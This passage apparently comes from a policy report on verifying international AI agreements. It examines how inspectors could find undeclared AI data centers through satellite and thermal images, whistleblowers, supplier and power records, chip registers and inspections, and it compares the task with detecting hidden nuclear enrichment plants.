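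Sentinel-2 has a resolution of 10 meters, so each pixel covers 100 square meters. The Ajman site would fill about 1,000 pixels, enough to follow its outline as it grows. A 2,000-square-meter building with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fill only about 20 pixels, so an analyst could see that something new had appeared but not what it was. These free images could help the analyst decide where to buy sharper ones, although ordinary new buildings such as supermarkets would look the same in them.

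Smaller data centers may have no revealing construction stage, because a company can install computers in an existing building. North Korea similarly adapted the old fuel factory at Yongbyon to house centrifuges.

### What thermal images add

Ordinary images show how much cooling equipment a data center has, but not whether it is running. Thermal images can help determine this because they record the heat that surfaces give off. Epoch already uses thermal images from drones to work out when some sites start operating. A satellite could do the same without needing permission to fly over the site.

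Commercial satellites have only recently become sharp enough to take detailed thermal images of data centers. On 16 December 2025, SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, published a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The company said the image showed activity in the cooling systems and substations. On 30 March 2026 it launched the HotSat-2 satellite, which also has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation expects images this sharp to show useful signs at data centers, but left testing this to future research.

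In a thermal image with 3.5-meter pixels, a 2,000-square-meter building covers about 160 pixels, enough to distinguish a hot row of cooling equipment from a cooler roof. A 12-meter container is only three or four pixels long, so thermal images are likely to lose detail at the same small sizes where ordinary images stop being useful.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest comparing thermal images taken at different times of day. Computers in a data center run day and night, so the building may stay within a narrow range of temperatures, while an office warms up in working hours and cools afterward. This comparison would help distinguish data centers from many ordinary buildings, but a steelworks or paper mill can also run around the clock.

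The Rockdale image shows why heat cannot identify an AI data center. A bitcoin mine is also a building full of computers that run continuously and need a lot of cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures that list 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Many of these mines would be as warm as an AI data center with tens of thousands of H100-equivalents.

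SatVu also knew the Rockdale site's location and purpose before it published the image, so the image supports the claim that satellites can monitor a known data center's activity, but not the claim that they can find an unknown one by its heat. The company has a commercial interest in both claims.

Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW limit assumes that nobody is hiding the data center. Concealment would lower detection rates, but public research gives little idea of how much. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest of these would be difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), also think that ordinary and infrared images could help to identify hidden data centers, especially when inspectors can visit suspected sites. Once inside, inspectors could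 identify the type of chips and count them.

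## Information that could lead to a hidden data center

Inspectors can't enter every large building with cooling equipment, so they need a reason to visit a particular one. In 2002 the NCRI gave investigators a location, a front company and the names of managers. In a 2023 comparison of nuclear and AI verification, Baker counted four countries where the IAEA had investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. He concluded that the agency began investigating in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In the fourth country, Iraq, the UN Security Council had given the agency exceptional powers after the 1991 Gulf War. The Iranian case is less certain than the others, because Baker relied on Lewis's argument that American officials briefed the agency before the NCRI went public.

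### Insiders

Someone who works at a secret data center can reveal its purpose, which no image shows, and whether the owner is trying to hide it. Many people would know at least something about the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, lists construction workers, guards, suppliers, purchasing staff and AI engineers. As a rough guide to the number of engineers, it counts the people credited in papers on well-known AI models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini.

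If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one did. If the government confined the secret to 30 people, the chance would fall to 26 percent. In practice, the government would also choose loyal staff and watch them. It couldn't be as selective about construction workers, but they may know only that they built a data center, which is legal, and would have no way of knowing that the government had left it off a declaration.

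Baker and colleagues propose a formal program in which employees could confidentially check what their employer had declared about their own work and report anything false. Because a government could monitor its citizens' phones and computers, it would have to send employees regularly to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time so that its length wouldn't reveal an informant. Inspectors could pay rewards, but only for allegations they had confirmed by other means.

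The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023, so whistleblower programs can work against companies. This is weak evidence that they would work against a government hiding its own project, because an informant might face a treason charge. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these programs are, and they expect the number of potential informants to shrink as AI takes over engineering work.

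Another possible lead is a group of prominent AI researchers leaving their jobs for an unnamed employer. Two of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor where AI researchers work. Such monitoring could reveal that a secret project exists, but it might not lead to the building. Unlike centrifuge technicians, who have to work where the centrifuges are, AI researchers can use computers hundreds of kilometers away.

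### Suppliers and electricity

The NCRI named Kala Electric as the company handling equipment for Natanz, and Hibbs reported that American analysts had also studied Iran's purchases. A data center needs chips, network switches, chillers, transformers and generators, and a supplier's records can show who bought them, how many, and where they went. A delivery address is especially useful because image analysts can start from a street instead of a whole country.

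A government can hide its purchases of data center equipment by splitting the order between front companies and having everything delivered to a warehouse first. Hospitals and factories also buy chillers and transformers, so those sales alone are weak evidence of a hidden data center. AI chips have fewer uses, but nearly all their buyers are legitimate too.

Baker describes a stricter method from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran had to get the UN Security Council's approval, mostly through a commission, for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. Inspectors could treat a purchase outside this channel as suspicious without first working out what the buyer wanted it for. A similar channel for AI chips would need the consent of the buying country and help from the selling countries.

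Electricity records can also provide leads by showing a data center's high and nearly constant power use. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, refrigerated buildings and some factories have the same pattern. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, which they are unlikely to get if the government hiding the site controls the utility. The owner could avoid the utility's records by generating power on the site, although analysts might then see the turbines from above.

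### Counting chips

Investigators can also start from the number of chips in the world and look for those they cannot account for. Using Epoch AI's estimates, Koopmanschap and Barten reported in 2026 that researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of small known companies and unknown owners.

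A chip is untraced if researchers could not identify its owner from the sources they had. It may be in an ordinary data center owned by a private company with no reason to publish its purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many more of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

If a secret site held 100,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips, all of them untraced, a chip picked at random would have a 0.5 percent chance of being there. Learning that the chip was untraced would raise the chance to only 2.2 percent, because the other 4.4 million untraced chips would be somewhere innocent. To rule out the site by counting, investigators would have to account for more than 99.5 percent of all chips. An error of 0.5 percent in the estimate of world production would be as large as the whole site.

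Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so chips that might remain untraced as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. This limit holds only if the known owners aren't hiding any of their own chips. A company that openly bought 2 million chips could install 100,000 of them at a secret site, and researchers would still count them as traced.

Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Researchers could name the owners of 78 percent of the chips, but the edition of Epoch's catalog that Koopmanschap and Barten used matched only 15 percent to particular data centers. A larger, more recent edition still covers less than half of the world's AI computing. A large cloud company has many sites, may rent space in other companies' buildings, and can move its chips between them.

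A register of serial numbers and locations would help, and seven of the eight proposals include one. Baker describes a way to check it that another researcher, Yonadav Shavit, had suggested. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask the operator to show them those chips. If a share m of the registered chips is missing, a random sample of n chips will include at least one missing chip with this probability:

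Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If the company with 2 million chips had moved 100,000 of them, 5 percent would be missing, and inspectors would need to ask for only 59 chips to have a 95 percent chance of noticing. If the register covered all 20.2 million chips in the world and 100,000 were missing, they would need to ask for about 600.

This is far less work than searching a country for a building. But it would show only that chips were missing, not where they went, and some would be missing for innocent reasons such as breakage. The check also fails if owners can forge serial numbers or never register some chips. Baker therefore adds monitoring at chip factories, including instruments on the machines and checks on outgoing shipments. He also suggests a minimum holding period, so that an operator can't claim to have just shipped the requested chip elsewhere.

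Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend focusing on chips rather than searching for secret data centers. They argue that such sites may be hard to detect, that developers may increasingly train a model across many sites, and that only a few companies make the chips. At first, inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips, and install cameras to check that the chips stay there.

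Future chips could prove roughly where they are by answering signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could send replies from a different place. This method requires new chips or an added processor, so it would not locate most chips already in use.

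### A hypothetical site with 100,000 H100s

Suppose an agreement requires its members to declare every data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and one government secretly builds a site with 100,000 H100s and registers the building as a metalworks. The computers would draw about 100 MW by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. If cooling and electrical losses add 30 percent, the site would need 130 MW.

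The first lead comes from a technician who installed some of the cooling equipment. He tells a foreign embassy that there is a very large data center on an industrial estate outside a certain city. He knows who made the chillers but not what the computers do. The manufacturer, in another country, confirms that it sold an unfamiliar trading company equipment for a site of more than 100 MW. If the manufacturer were in the same country as the site, investigators might have to rely on the technician's word alone.

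Image analysts now have only one industrial estate to search. They find long rows of chillers, a substation and backup generators beside a windowless building, and archived images show when construction began. Thermal images show the cooling system running day and night. The analysts can be fairly sure the building is a data center well above the limit for declaration. But if their capacity estimate could be off by a factor of two, as Epoch's can, they might put the true 130 MW anywhere from 65 to 260 MW. They also can't tell whether the computers use AI chips.

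Suppose inspectors ask about a suspected data center, and the government says it is a bitcoin mine, which the agreement doesn't cover. A false explanation can help inspectors if it conflicts with other evidence. Baker recounts that Syria told the IAEA some suspicious material was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The bitcoin explanation would be easy to test, because outsiders can quickly check the results of cryptocurrency mining. A claim that the computers ran weather forecasts would be harder to disprove.

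Without a right of access, investigators would know the site's location and approximate power use, and they might have caught the government in a lie, but they would not have seen any chips. Other governments could publish the images or threaten sanctions to press for access. Public pressure may have helped get ElBaradei into Natanz in 2003, when Iran had no legal duty to admit him, but Iran has kept inspectors out of Pickaxe Mountain.

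A right of access may not be enough if the conditions for using it are too strict. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreements allow "special inspections" of undeclared places, but according to Baker, governments generally consider them appropriate only when the agency already has credible evidence of a violation. The agency did not conduct one in Syria after Israel bombed the suspected reactor. Requiring evidence first defeats the purpose of an inspection when the best evidence is inside the building. An agreement could instead allow challenge inspections, which inspectors can demand at short notice to resolve a suspicion.

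Once inside, inspectors could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's records. That would prove the government had failed to declare the site and might reveal who supplied it. They would also need logs, stored files or staff testimony to learn what the computers had done.

Delaying inspectors would help a government hiding a data center more than it helped Iran. A site this size could reach the highest proposed training limit in about five months. Inspectors waited about that long to take samples at Kala Electric and still found uranium particles. But a data center's operators could finish training a model, copy it elsewhere and remove the chips, leaving no physical trace of what they had computed. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, Daley (2026) warns that detection after a model has been trained and copied "provides information, not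 a warning".

The government could also split its chips among several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 H100s in total. Each would draw about 6.5 MW, and satellites may start to miss data centers below 10 MW. Each would also fall below the declaration limit in this example. However, the government would need more builders and deliveries, which would give investigators more chances to find a lead.

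### Comparison with centrifuge plants

The small centrifuge plant in the table is the 1,000-machine plant Habib described. The data center's floor area is Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for a smaller site, scaled up.

| | Small centrifuge plant | Site with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.2 MW | 130 MW |
| Floor area | 500 square meters | About 20,000 square meters |
| Duty to declare it | Yes, under safeguards agreements | None under any current treaty |
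| Similar lawful sites | Few | Hundreds or more |
| Source of key equipment | Domestic workshops or smugglers | A few advanced chip makers |
| Evidence of past use | Uranium particles and records | Software, files and records |

Investigators' clearest advantage is the data center's power use, which is 650 times that of the centrifuge plant. At the same power per machine, even the 50,000 centrifuges Iran planned for Natanz would draw only about 10 MW.

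Chip makers' records could also help inspectors find a hidden data center, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. They think nobody could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips. Iran, by contrast, learned to make its own centrifuges from drawings and parts bought abroad. But monitoring chip makers would mainly help track future sales, and millions of chips are already in use. China also has its own chip makers, which may not share their records with foreign inspectors.

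The law is a bigger obstacle. An undeclared plant that is enriching uranium breaches a country's safeguards agreement, so finding one is important evidence. An undeclared data center is usually just a business, and until governments agree on a duty to declare large ones, even an accurate tip would not be an allegation of wrongdoing.

A data center's purpose is also harder to establish than a centrifuge plant's. Inspectors at a centrifuge plant can measure how far its operators have enriched uranium, but the same chips can train a prohibited model one month and run a shopping website the next without any visible change. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors have never had to verify what software computers were running. Daley puts AI data centers between missile silos, which are easy to recognize, and industrial fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

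### Inspections and secrecy

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each designed to detect violations even if the others fail. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, supplier records and inspections of suspected sites as supplements, because a determined government could evade them.

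The supplements can still make hiding a data center riskier. For example, a government could put a data center underwater to hide it from satellites, but few companies have experience building underwater data centers. The government might have to hire one of these companies, and an employee could then report the project.

Six layers may provide less protection than they appear to. A government that can frighten its staff into silence weakens both whistleblower programs and interviews, and probably makes spying harder too. The technical layers would help find a secret site mainly if its chips had built-in locks or inspectors had tracked them since they left the factory. To find chips already in private hands, investigators would depend heavily on informants and the supplementary methods.

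Scher and Thiergart rely more on physical access. Most of the technical methods they examined need years of research, but they argue that inspectors inside data centers can often serve the same purpose. This would make an agreement possible sooner, if governments were willing to admit the inspectors.

Countries may refuse inspections because inspectors could learn their secrets. Daley points out that the same chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector checking for a prohibited training run could learn how fast a country can expand its computing, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading AI company organizes its work. Limiting what inspectors see leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks. Better analysis software does not solve the problem, because it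 can also extract more secrets from the same data.

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors would have needed to visit sites because seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, though Daley notes that they disagreed about other matters too. Governments could similarly drop the hardest part of an AI agreement if they can't agree on inspections.

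Baker and colleagues suggest running compliance tests on secure computers that reveal little more than whether a company has passed. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to check what information inspectors collected and kept, but he doubts that anyone has shown this can work against a hostile government. Unfounded tips are also a problem. Inspectors who acted on the NCRI's Lavizan-3 claim would have demanded entry to a company that made identity documents.

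The secrecy objection is weaker when inspectors only need to know whether an undeclared data center exists. They can count chips without seeing any software, and Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Governments could reduce the problem by limiting how many AI chips a country owns, because inspectors would not need to know how anyone used them. But such a limit would also restrict harmless computing. A limit on training runs would affect fewer users, but inspectors would have to examine what the computers were doing.
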